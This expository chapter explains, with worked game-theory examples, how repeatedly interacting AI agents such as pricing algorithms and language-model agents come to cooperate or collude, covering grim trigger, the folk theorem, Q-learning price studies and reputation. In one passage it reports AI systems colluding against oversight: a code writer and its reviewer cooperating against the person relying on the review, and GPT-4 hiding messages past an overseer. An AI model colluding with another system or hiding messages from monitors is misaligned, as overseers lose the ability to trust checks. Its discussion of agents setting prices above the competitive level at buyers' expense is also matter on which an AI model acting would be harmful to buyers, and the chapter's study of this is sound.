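# Cooperation and collusion among AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly

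## What separates cooperation from collusion?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions on somebody's behalf, such as setting a shop's prices, bidding in an auction or checking another program's work. Many such agents deal with the same counterparts repeatedly, which changes their incentives, because each can respond later to what the other does now, by returning a favour or refusing the next one. Game theorists call the influence of expected later rounds on present behaviour the shadow of the future. Because of it, two agents that would take advantage of each other in a single meeting may hold back. Sometimes this benefits everyone, but when the agents hold back from competing, it harms other people.

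When agents work together, people call it cooperation if they welcome it and collusion if they don't, though the agents may be doing exactly the same thing in both cases.

### One game, with and without buyers

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) used it to build a theory of how self-interested parties come to help each other. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0.

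If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 5 points instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 instead of 0. Defecting scores higher either way, and since both players can work this out, both defect and score 1 when they could have scored 3. This result is the one-shot equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium of the single game): each player does the best it can against the other when there is no later round. Taking turns exploiting each other is worse than mutual cooperation, because 5 and 0 average only 2.5. If the players expect to meet again, a defector may lose more in later rounds than the 2 points it gains now, depending on how much those later rounds count.

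Suppose two sellers offer an identical good that costs 20 per unit to make. At a price of *p*, buyers purchase 100 − *p* units in total, as if a hundred people each wanted one unit, with the keenest willing to pay almost 100 and the least keen almost nothing. Buyers go to the cheaper seller and divide evenly if the prices match.

If both sellers charge 60, they sell 40 units at a margin of 40 and earn 1,600 together, or 800 each. The good is worth up to 40 more to buyers than they pay, and 20 more on average, so buyers gain 800 in total. But a seller who cuts the price to 59 takes the whole market, sells 41 units at a margin of 39, and earns 1,599 while the rival earns nothing. Either seller can profit from some small cut at any shared price above 20, so in a single round competition drives the price down to cost. At 20 the sellers earn nothing, and buyers purchase 80 units and gain an average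 of 40 on each, or 3,200 in total.

| What the two do | Prisoner's dilemma (points) | Two sellers (profit) | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (both charge 60) | 3 and 3 | 800 and 800 | 800 |
| One gives way to temptation (59 against 60) | 5 and 0 | 1,599 and 0 | 840.50 |
| Neither holds back (both end at 20) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 3,200 |

Without the last column, the sellers are in a near-exact prisoner's dilemma, with a price of 60 as mutual cooperation. The fit is not exact because the two lowest payoffs tie. A seller at 60 whose rival undercuts it earns nothing, and so does a seller at 20. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives a full prisoner's dilemma, without the tie. Two firms earn 4 each if both charge a high price and 2 each if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and its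 rival earns 1.

The harm is visible once the buyers' column is included. Raising the price from 20 to 60 costs buyers 2,400. The sellers collect 1,600 of that, and the other 800 is lost because forty sales no longer happen, all to people who would have paid more than the good cost to make.

The buyers are outsiders, meaning people whom the agents' conduct affects but who are no party to their cooperation. The usual table for the prisoner's dilemma leaves outsiders out, although the story behind the game's name includes them. Two suspects who both keep silent are cooperating with each other, and the public might well prefer that one of them talked. Axelrod's own first examples include acquaintances who return each other's dinner invitations, a journalist who gives a source favourable coverage in the hope of more leaks, and a firm that charges high prices expecting its only large rival to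 do likewise, "to their mutual advantage and at the expense of the consumer". The dinner guests harm nobody, but the journalist's readers get a slanted story and the firms' customers overpay. Axelrod was asking how cooperation can arise among egoists with no authority to enforce it, and for that question the three examples belong together. The differences between them matter only for judging whether the cooperation is a good thing.

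### Three definitions of collusion

Harm to buyers looks like the obvious test, yet economists and lawyers both define collusion in other ways, and they have reasons.

Economists don't define collusion by high prices alone, because high prices have many causes. They call a price above the one-shot equilibrium supracompetitive, and Harrington points out that firms can get one without colluding, by lobbying the government for a price floor. He therefore says that firms collude when they "use strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme", one that rewards a firm for keeping to the high price and punishes it for departing. In the market above, for example, sellers could charge 60 as long as everyone has charged at least 60, and charge 20 forever once anyone has gone below. A seller who undercuts then gets 1,599 once and gives up 800 in every later round. Harrington likens the arrangement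 to a contract that no court enforces. The penalty has to be heavy enough to deter undercutting, and carrying it out has to be in the other firms' own interest, or the threat won't be credible. He adds that the firms need some mutual understanding that they are all using such a strategy.

Lawyers look for an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts now read it as a ban on agreements among competitors to limit competition. In practice, they want evidence that the firms communicated. Harrington describes a chain in which communication leads to collusion and collusion leads to high prices, and he places liability at the communication. This is why he wrote "Collusion is legal", describing American law at the time. Courts are reluctant to go further for a practical reason: a judge can hardly order a firm to set its prices without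 thinking about how its rivals will react.

Explicit collusion rests on a communicated agreement, which software can carry out. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes the *Topkins* case, in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code telling their pricing software to apply them. In tacit collusion, firms watch and respond to each other's moves without communicating an agreement. This can fully meet Harrington's definition of collusion without breaking the law. Conversely, two managers who exchange assurances and then undercut each other anyway have made the agreement that the law prohibits, even though no buyer has paid more.

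Researchers in AI safety use a third, wider definition. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call collusion "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". They acknowledge that no definition is universal, but theirs has to be wide because they are worried about more than prices. Several methods for keeping AI systems safe use one system to check another, and the check is useful only if the two do not cooperate. For example, one program might write code and a second review it, with both scoring a point whenever the code passes. The outsider is the person relying on the review. Because both programs gain from the same outcome, there may be no temptation to undercut and so no need for punishment. An economist who held to the reward–punishment test could not call this collusion, but Hammond and colleagues do.

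The weak spot in their definition is the word "unwanted", because it doesn't specify who must object. The owners of two pricing agents may be delighted with a price of 60 and would call the price war unwanted. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) similarly refers to "cooperative behavior that is undesired", and lists the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation among the field's open problems. To draw that boundary, the definition needs to refer to outsiders or to a rule that protects them. From here on, collusion means cooperation among agents that gains at the expense of outsiders or breaks a rule made to protect them, unless a study uses another definition.

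"At the expense of" in that sentence means that the gain comes from someone else's loss. The gain from a price of 60 comes from buyers paying more. Two sellers who share a delivery van may take customers from a third who has no van, but their gain comes from the petrol they save, and some of the saving may reach the buyers.

### Two kinds of agent, and a case that splits the definitions

Much of the evidence on pricing programs comes from Q-learners. A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action, and each cell holds a running estimate of the profit, immediate and later, that the action will bring in that situation. In Harrington's two-price market the situation is the pair of prices charged last round. That makes four rows and two columns, eight numbers altogether. Each round the program finds its row and picks the price with the highest number, except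 that now and then it tries another price as an experiment. Then it corrects the number for the price it chose. In the set-up that Calvano and colleagues made standard in 2020, the correction is

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the new row).

The 0.95 is the discount factor, which means that a payoff of 1 next round is worth 0.95 today. With two sellers and 15 possible prices each, there are 225 situations and 3,375 numbers to learn, and the learner experiments less and less as it goes on. The table doesn't represent buyers, and it includes only the rival's price from the last round. It is uncertain how far results from such a simple learner apply to commercial software. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms use Q-learning especially widely to set prices.

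The three definitions can classify the same pair of these programs differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in this market. Prices settled on average about two-thirds of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to the monopoly price, so buyers were paying well over the competitive price. The sellers had exchanged no messages, so a lawyer would find no agreement. For an economist, whether they colluded depends on why prices stayed high. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a round, the rival's price fell and then both prices recovered, which they interpreted as punishment followed by forgiveness. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso got the same sequence, but they also got it when they forced a seller to *raise* its price. They calculated that the best available departure from the high price would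 have increased a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. Since departing would have been profitable despite the rival's response, that response was not what kept sellers at the high price. These pairs were therefore not colluding by Harrington's definition, but they probably were by the safety researchers' definition, though one can doubt whether two programs that neither threaten nor promise anything are "cooperating".

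With another learning algorithm, whether economists would call the outcome collusion can change from one run to the next. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that learned punishments made one-round price cuts unprofitable in 36% of simulations. Where high prices lacked that support, the gain from cheating was typically only hundredths of a percent. Some economists have responded by broadening the term, so readers have to check which sense a paper uses. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* applies "algorithmic collusion" to any supracompetitive price that algorithms produce. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, keep the narrow sense. In their model, two short-sighted firms drift up to collusive prices even though they have no way to collude.

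A language-model agent works very differently. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The agent receives a written description of its situation (its costs, last week's prices, an instruction to earn as much as possible) and writes a reply, which ordinary software converts into a price or a move. It may keep notes on earlier rounds. A Q-learner starts with meaningless numbers and needs many rounds to improve them (two million in the experiment just described), while a language model has already been trained on much of what people have written about price wars and cartels. Its written reasoning also gives researchers more to examine. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues asked whether such agents reason about the risk of a price war as well as whether they respond to a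 rival's past prices. An agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice, so researchers still have to study the prices themselves to see whether it responds to its rival.

Language-model agents can also talk to each other, which makes tacit collusion harder to distinguish from explicit collusion. Hammond and colleagues suspect that the distinction may not hold for systems whose communication can look so different from ours. They cite a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4, now an old model, hid messages in innocent-looking text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. An investigator could read all of such an exchange without finding evidence of an agreement.

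Choosing a definition does not settle whether the same mechanism produces both good and bad cooperation. If both depend on agents expecting to deal with each other again and being able to answer in kind, then measures that stop agents from fixing prices, such as hiding their moves from each other, are liable to stop them from helping each other too. Somebody then has to decide how much helpful cooperation to give up to prevent price-fixing. The Q-learners studied by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the mechanism may not always be the same, and removing threats will not lower a price that does not depend on them.

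## When is it worth holding back today for the sake of later rounds?

A seller who undercuts a shared price of 60 makes 1,599 in that round instead of 800. Whether the extra 799 is worth taking depends on how the rival responds and how much the seller values later profits. The seller discounts those profits by multiplying next round's payoff by a discount factor, δ, which can reflect both impatience and doubt that there will be a next round. If an agent values money next round at 95% of money now, and sees a 90% chance of a next round, its δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. It multiplies a payoff two rounds away by δ twice, and so on.

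### The basic condition

The simplest punishment is permanent, like the sellers' threat to charge 20 forever after any undercutting. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. An agent's payoff is C in a round when both hold back, D in the round when it cheats, and N in every round after that, when neither holds back.

An agent that holds back for good earns C in every round, which is worth this much today:

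C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

An agent that cheats now earns D once and N from then on:

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns that into C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and collecting the δ terms gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The numerator is the gain from cheating once. The denominator is the cheater's payoff minus the payoff under punishment. If cheating isn't worthwhile in this round, it won't be worthwhile in a later one either, because the agents face the same future in every round.

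In the prisoner's dilemma, C is 3, D is 5 and N is 1, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. For the two sellers, C is 800, D is just under 1,600 and N is 0, so δ must be at least (1,600 − 800)/(1,600 − 0), which is also 0.5. The condition does not include buyers' losses, so the sellers would need the same δ even if the high price cost buyers ten times as much.

Grim trigger also meets Harrington's requirement that carrying out a punishment be in the punisher's own interest. Once each agent expects the other never to hold back again, its best choice is not to hold back either.

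Punishment can deter cheating even if the agents return to holding back after a fixed number of bad rounds. A cheater then gains D − C once and loses C − N in each bad round. These two amounts are equal in both examples (2 points in the dilemma and 800 in the market), so punishment works only if the discounted bad rounds (δ + δ² + …) add up to at least 1. One bad round is never enough for an agent with a δ below 1. Two are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and three if it is at least about 0.54. Most of the deterrent effect comes from the early bad rounds, so agents that forgive after a few rounds need only slightly more patience than agents that never forgive.

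### More sellers and slower reactions

With *n* sellers sharing the market at 60, each earns 1,600/*n*, but a seller who undercuts still takes nearly the whole 1,600. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (1,600 − 1,600/n)/1,600 = 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers need a δ of 0.67 and four need 0.75, because each extra seller reduces the reward for holding back without reducing the temptation to stop.

Slow reactions have a similar effect. If rivals notice a cut only after *k* rounds, the cheater collects D for *k* rounds before the punishment starts. The same steps as above give δ^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − N), where the right-hand side is the old threshold for δ. With two sellers and a delay of two rounds, δ² must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71.

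| Lowest δ that sustains a price of 60 | Rivals notice after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sellers | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 4 sellers | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 10 sellers | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The gain from undercutting a rival's price depends on how much time passes before the rival responds. A seller can benefit for up to an hour if the rival uses a program that checks prices hourly, or a month if the rival's manager relies on a monthly report. Quick responses also make it pointless for programs that exchange favours to take one and not return it.

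### When rivals cannot see the cheating

These figures make price-fixing look far too easy. Suppose sellers discount future money only for interest, valuing money a year away at 95% of money now, and are sure that the market will continue. If they react within a month, their δ from one month to the next is about 0.996. By the formula above, as many as 234 of them could then hold the price at 60, though nobody expects so many sellers to manage it.

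*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) set out to explain why large groups of firms fail to fix prices, even though firms can gain from doing so however many of them there are. (An oligopoly is a market with few sellers.) Stigler's explanation was that sellers secretly cut prices, for example by giving one customer a private discount, and that enforcing an agreement consists mainly of finding these cuts.

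Stigler first calculated how likely rivals are to discover a seller's secret discounts. If the chance that some rival hears of any one discount is *p*, the chance that rivals hear of at least one out of *m* discounts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With *p* at 1%, a seller who gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63.4% chance of discovery, and one who gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be found out. A seller can therefore safely give discounts to a few large customers but not to many small ones, so Stigler predicted that collusion would work better against small buyers. He also predicted that it would work well against governments. When an official opens sealed bids in public and reads out each bidder's price, a cartel learns at once which member has cheated, so a procedure that seems to protect taxpayers helps the cartel enforce its agreement.

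If nobody reports the discount, a seller has to infer it from the customers who leave, and customers also leave for innocent reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player should lose about 15 rounds in 50. Losing 20 is weak evidence of cheating, since a player using a fair die would lose at least that many about 8% of the time. Losing at least 40 in 100 would happen about 2% of the time, and losing at least 400 in 1,000 practically never. The player loses 40% of the rounds in all three cases, but needs a long record to be sure of the cheating.

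Stigler calculated how much business a secret price-cutter could take from a rival before the losses looked suspicious. In a market with two sellers and 100 buyers, 95% of whom normally stay with their supplier, the cheater can add 3.1% to its sales. With ten sellers, it can add 4.2% at the expense of each of its nine rivals, or about 38% in total. No single rival loses enough to be confident that anyone cheated, which explains why large groups fail to sustain collusion much better than impatience does.

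Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked what a cartel would do if its members understood this problem from the start. In their model, sellers choose how much to produce and see only the market price, not each other's output. The price falls when somebody overproduces, but also when demand is weak. When sellers choose quantities, the one-shot equilibrium, called the Cournot equilibrium, is less harsh than the price war described above. With the same demand and costs, two sellers would each make about 27 units and the price would settle near 47.

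The cartel in the model picks a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, every seller keeps its output low. When the price drops below it, they all switch to the Cournot output for a fixed number of periods and then return to low output. A seller that secretly makes a little more than its share earns more today but raises the chance of a price war tomorrow. The cartel sets the trigger and the length of the price war so that these two effects exactly balance.

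Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, but weak demand still sometimes sets off a price war. The sellers know that demand was to blame, but they go through with the war because overproducing would become profitable if they excused low prices whenever everyone was probably innocent. In Green and Porter's example with weekly prices, each normal week has a 2.5% chance of setting off a war, and each war lasts ten weeks. This means roughly forty normal weeks for every ten bad ones, or about one war a year. Porter had estimated similar figures for American rail freight in the 1880s.

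Before Green and Porter's model, economists and officials had often taken a price war as a sign that a cartel was breaking down and needed no attention. In the model, regular price wars help keep a working cartel together. Buyers get low prices for about ten weeks in fifty. They may also benefit in the other forty, because the most profitable scheme can involve sellers giving up some profit in normal times so that wars come less often. Green and Porter thought that sellers would probably need an explicit agreement to set up anything so intricate, though a tacit one was logically possible.

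Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) note that sellers in Stigler's theory know each other's quantities but not prices, while sellers in Green and Porter's theory know the market price but not each other's quantities. A pricing program that reads its rival's posted price every round avoids both problems, unless the rival also gives discounts off that price.

### A known last round

All of this assumes that there may always be another round. Suppose both agents know they will meet exactly ten times. In round ten they have no later rounds to consider, so both defect regardless of what happened before. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning runs back to round one. This holds however patient the agents are, and for a thousand rounds as well as for ten. Two sellers who knew the date their market would close would charge 20 from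 the first day.

People facing a known last round often cooperate anyway, at least until the end is near. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that this can be rational if the players are slightly unsure about each other. A player might suspect, for example, that its partner plays tit-for-tat and will return cooperation for cooperation however few rounds remain. Even a selfish partner then has a reason to behave that way for a while, because revealing its selfishness would end a profitable arrangement.

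A rough calculation with the dilemma's points shows that even a small chance of a reciprocating partner can justify cooperating at first. Suppose there are ten rounds and the partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth scores 32, while defecting throughout scores 14. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating once and then defecting scores 9 instead of 10. The possible gain is 18 points and the possible loss is 1, so it is worth opening with cooperation if the chance of a tit-for-tat partner is more than 1 in 19. With only two rounds left, that chance must be more than 1 in 3, which is why cooperation tends to collapse towards the end.

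Doubt about the end date can also stop the unravelling. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end, and the backward argument uses every one of those steps.

Experiments broadly support these ideas. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* directly tested the explanation by Kreps and colleagues and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games with a fixed end against games of the same expected length that ended at random, and found that people cooperated significantly more when the end was random. Another experiment, in which people contributed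 to a shared fund, found no such difference in overall contributions, though they fell further between the first and last rounds when players knew which round would be the last.

### Which outcome do they reach?

Even if the two sellers are patient enough and have no last round in sight, the condition doesn't determine what they will charge. At a shared price of 40, they sell 60 units at a margin of 20 and earn 600 each. A small cut would bring one of them nearly 1,200, so the threshold is 600/1,200, or 0.5, as it is for every shared price above 20 and up to 60. They could even keep charging 80, which would also earn them 600 each. A cheater would then do best by dropping to 60 and taking 1,600, so the threshold would be 0.625. Both sellers and buyers are worse off at 80 than at 60, and the buyers lose more. Charging 20 in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are.

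The folk theorem is a general result about this, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone had published a proof. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version in which sufficiently patient agents can sustain any outcome they all prefer to the one-shot equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, used harsher threats to show that two sufficiently patient agents can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the other could force on it.

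Such threats are harder to make credible, because holding a cheater to its worst payoff may hurt the agent that does it. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to limit the punishment to a set number of rounds and to punish anyone who fails to take part. With three or more agents, the proof needs an extra condition so that the others can reward an agent for doing its share of the punishing. These refinements make no difference in the dilemma or the price-setting market, because the worst payoff one agent can force on the other (1 in the dilemma, 0 in the market) is what both get in the one-shot equilibrium.

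The folk theorem describes what agents could sustain if they were already doing it, but doesn't predict what they will do. Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, cites it as a theoretical foundation for expecting language-model agents to collude, arguing that they are patient enough because they are built to maximise discounted future rewards. Even if that were true, it would not follow that they will collude, because a price of 20 in every round is also an equilibrium for patient agents.

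Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a repeated game with a known last round can have any of the outcomes possible without one, even if players see only a tiny chance that their partner is irrational. Which outcome results depends on the kind of irrationality they think possible. They also note that a fixed end may allow a similar range of outcomes when the single game has several equilibria, since players can reserve the better equilibrium for partners who behaved well.

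### What people do in the laboratory

Because theory permits many outcomes, researchers have run experiments to see what people choose. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) reviews this work and re-analyses the original data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In these experiments, two people play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round a random draw decides whether there will be another. The players know the probability of another round, which serves as the discount factor. When a game ends, each player starts a new one, usually with somebody else.

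The earliest experiments of this kind, in the 1970s and 1980s, had found only a weak effect. In one of them, raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% raised cooperation from 19% to 36%. But each participant had played only one game under each set of odds. From the later data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated what people would do with the same payoffs as they gained experience:

| Chance of another round | Cooperate at the start of game 1 | Game 7 | Game 15 |
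|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

For these payoffs, δ must be at least one-third to meet the condition. Beginners hardly respond to the odds of another round. By their fifteenth game, people have mostly stopped cooperating when they can expect too few further rounds to support it, while four in five cooperate when they can expect many.

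Across all the experiments, though, meeting the condition was far from enough to ensure cooperation. In the fifteenth game, 53% of people cooperated in the first round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, against 17% where it could not. Some treatments that met the condition had very little cooperation. The condition assumes that the other player is using grim trigger, but a real player can't be sure of that. It leaves out the first-round loss from cooperating with a partner who always defects.

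Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore looked at a stricter test, which is whether grim trigger is still the better choice when the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect always. With Axelrod's points, the game passes only if δ is at least 0.6. In the fifteenth game, 63% of people cooperated where the game passed this test and 20% where it failed. Passing did not guarantee that a majority cooperated, and cooperation was reliably high only where the game passed by a wide margin.

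The stricter test gives different results for the two running examples, which the basic condition treats alike. A player who cooperates alone in the dilemma loses a point, but a seller who charges 60 alone earns no less than it would at 20, so the seller's threshold stays at 0.5. In these two examples, at least, it is safer to make the first move towards fixing prices than towards mutual help.

Players' behavior after the first round supports the theory that cooperation rises with δ because players expect defection to be punished in later rounds. Three strategies (always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat) accounted for most participants in 15 of the 17 treatments where researchers had estimated strategies, and hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. People were also 12 percentage points more likely to open a game with cooperation if their previous partner had opened the last one that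 way, even though they were now usually playing someone else. Two groups with identical incentives could therefore end up cooperating at different rates because of who happened to meet whom.

Sellers also tend to collude more when there are fewer of them. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) studied laboratory markets in which people chose quantities, and found more collusion with two sellers than with four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that later studies mostly found the same when the sellers could not communicate. In one, output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and again from four to two. Another found more collusion with two sellers than with three, although the difference was not significant among the professional managers in its sample.

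Patience alone explains this result poorly. With the running example's demand and costs, when sellers choose quantities, the threshold for sharing the monopoly output rises from 0.53 for two sellers to 0.61 for four, much less than the rise from 0.5 to 0.75 when they set prices. Uncertainty about the others grows faster. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do falls from 80% with one rival to about half with three.

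## How do reciprocity and reputation lead AI agents to cooperate?

An agent that doesn't know what to expect from a partner can treat the partner as the partner has treated it, which is called direct reciprocity. The simplest form is tit-for-tat, in which the agent cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

### Tit-for-tat, feuds and forgiveness

Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous by running two prisoner's dilemma tournaments between computer programs. For the first, he invited game theorists to submit programs, and each program played every other in matches of 200 rounds. Some of the 14 entries were elaborate, but the simplest, tit-for-tat, won. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted it. Axelrod published the results and then held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries. Tit-for-tat won again, even though the entrants knew it had won the first.

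Tit-for-tat won on total points without ever outscoring a partner. It defects only after its partner has, so the best it can do in any match is tie. It won because it and many different partners scored well together, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. The top eight programs in the first tournament all had a policy of not defecting first.

Tit-for-tat forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again, so it deters cheating less well than permanent punishment, which needs a δ of only 0.5 with Axelrod's points. Against tit-for-tat, an agent can defect once, cooperate through one round of retaliation, and then carry on as before. It scores 5 and then 0, when steady cooperation would have brought 3 and 3. It gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so cheating is unprofitable only if 3δ ≥ 2, which means a δ of at least 2/3. (Defecting forever is the other way to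 cheat, and that pays only if δ is below 0.5, as it does under permanent punishment.)

Tit-for-tat also fails Harrington's test that punishing should be in the punisher's own interest. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have a δ above 2/3 and one defects by accident. If the other retaliates, they take turns exploiting each other, and the retaliator scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If it lets the defection pass, both go back to scoring 3 every round, which is worth more to players this patient. But a tit-for-tat player always retaliates, so one mistake starts a lasting cycle of retaliation.

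Occasional defections can start a feud that leaves both sides much worse off, as happened in the first tournament when a program called Joss met tit-for-tat. Joss played tit-for-tat too, except that it answered about one in ten of its partner's cooperative moves with a defection. After the first of these, the two programs took turns defecting in retaliation. Then Joss defected again in a round when it would otherwise have cooperated, and from that point both defected every time. They finished with 241 and 236 points, when cooperating throughout would have given them 600 each.

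In a long enough match between two tit-for-tat players, rare mistakes lower the average score as much as frequent ones. If both players occasionally err, they drift between mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the two one-sided outcomes, and in the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each. Their average score is (3 + 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 2.25, the same as if both had chosen every move by tossing a coin.

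Forgiving some defections at random prevents this. If a player forgives with probability *f*, cheating still gains 2 points but loses the 3 only when the partner retaliates. Cheating is then unprofitable if 3δ(1 − *f*) ≥ 2, so *f* can be at most 1 − 2/(3δ). Very patient players can therefore forgive up to a third of defections, and players with a δ of 0.9 can forgive about a quarter. When both forgive a third, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, Nowak and Sigmund (1992) simulated strategies competing over many generations and found that they evolved towards this generous version of tit for tat.

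Language models differ in how readily they forgive a partner that defects. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had several models play ten-round games against each other, against simple programmed strategies and against people. In the prisoner's dilemma, if its partner defected once, GPT-4, a model from 2023, kept defecting to the end, even when the partner cooperated from then on. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player might make mistakes. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than humans*, found that other early models forgave more and retaliated less than people do.

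Akata and colleagues also tried a game in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, so the fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 couldn't match the moves of a partner that alternated. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, which suggests that part of its difficulty was in using what it could infer about the partner.

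Agents can also learn reciprocity from play. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models (programs that predict what comes next from what has happened so far) by trial and error against varied co-players, so an agent had to work out during the match what sort of partner it had and adjust its play. An agent that adjusts like this is open to extortion, in which the partner responds so that the agent does best by cooperating often, while the partner takes the larger share. When two such agents trained together, each put this pressure on the other, and they ended up cooperating. This required only ordinary training and enough variety among the co-players, without a special learning rule. However, the test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and commercial agents face much messier situations.

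### Reputation among strangers

An agent that buys services from thousands of others may never deal with most of them twice, but it may still know how they treated someone else. Acting on that knowledge is called indirect reciprocity, and it depends on reputation.

*Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives a simple condition for direct reciprocity and another for indirect reciprocity. Suppose an agent can give up *c* to provide its partner with a benefit *b*. Refusing saves *c* now, but if the two meet again and the partner refuses in return, the agent loses *b*. Helping is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is greater than *c*/*b*. When agents don't meet again, the next partner can refuse to help in response, but only if it knows about the earlier refusal. The chance that it knows must then be greater than *c*/*b*. If answering a query takes one agent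 1 unit of computing and saves another 4, the chance must be above 25% in either case.

Reputation is harder to use than it looks, because a refusal on an agent's record may have been deserved. If others shun an agent for refusing to help a known cheat, nobody will want to punish cheats. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by using an older rule known as standing. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to cooperate with a partner who is also in good standing. Applying the rule takes much more information, because judging an agent requires knowing who its earlier partners were and what standing they had, which in turn depends on those partners' own earlier dealings.

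Strangers can sometimes cooperate without records. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) considered a community whose members meet at random and can't recognise each other. Each member cooperates until somebody defects against it, then defects against everyone it meets. Its victims do the same, so a single defection spreads until nobody cooperates. The prospect of this collapse deters members from defecting first.

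The deterrent works slowly. In a community of 100 that pairs off at random, a defection spreads to about half the members in six rounds and more than 90% in eight. Meanwhile, the original cheat goes on exploiting the rest. By a rough calculation with Axelrod's points, δ must be about 0.9 to sustain cooperation, compared with 0.5 for two agents who always meet each other. A very patient victim might also prefer to absorb its loss and keep the community cooperating, and Kandori needed an extra condition on the payoffs to rule that out. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, did without that condition by letting everyone watch a shared random signal that sometimes calls off the punishment. The signal also prevents an occasional mistake from destroying cooperation for good.

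The table lists what each arrangement requires agents to know. The last two, mediators and contracts, come from CoopEval and don't depend on agents meeting again.

| Arrangement | What an agent has to know | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | This partner's last move | A way to recognise the partner |
| Permanent punishment | Whether this partner has ever defected | A way to recognise the partner |
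| Simple reputation | What the partner did to others | A reliable record |
| Standing | Also whom those others had dealt with, and how | A long and detailed record |
| Spreading defection | Only what has happened to itself | A closed community of patient agents |
| Mediator | What the mediator will do in each case | Trust that the mediator will do it |
| Contract | What each action will cost or earn | Visible actions and enforceable payments |

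### CoopEval

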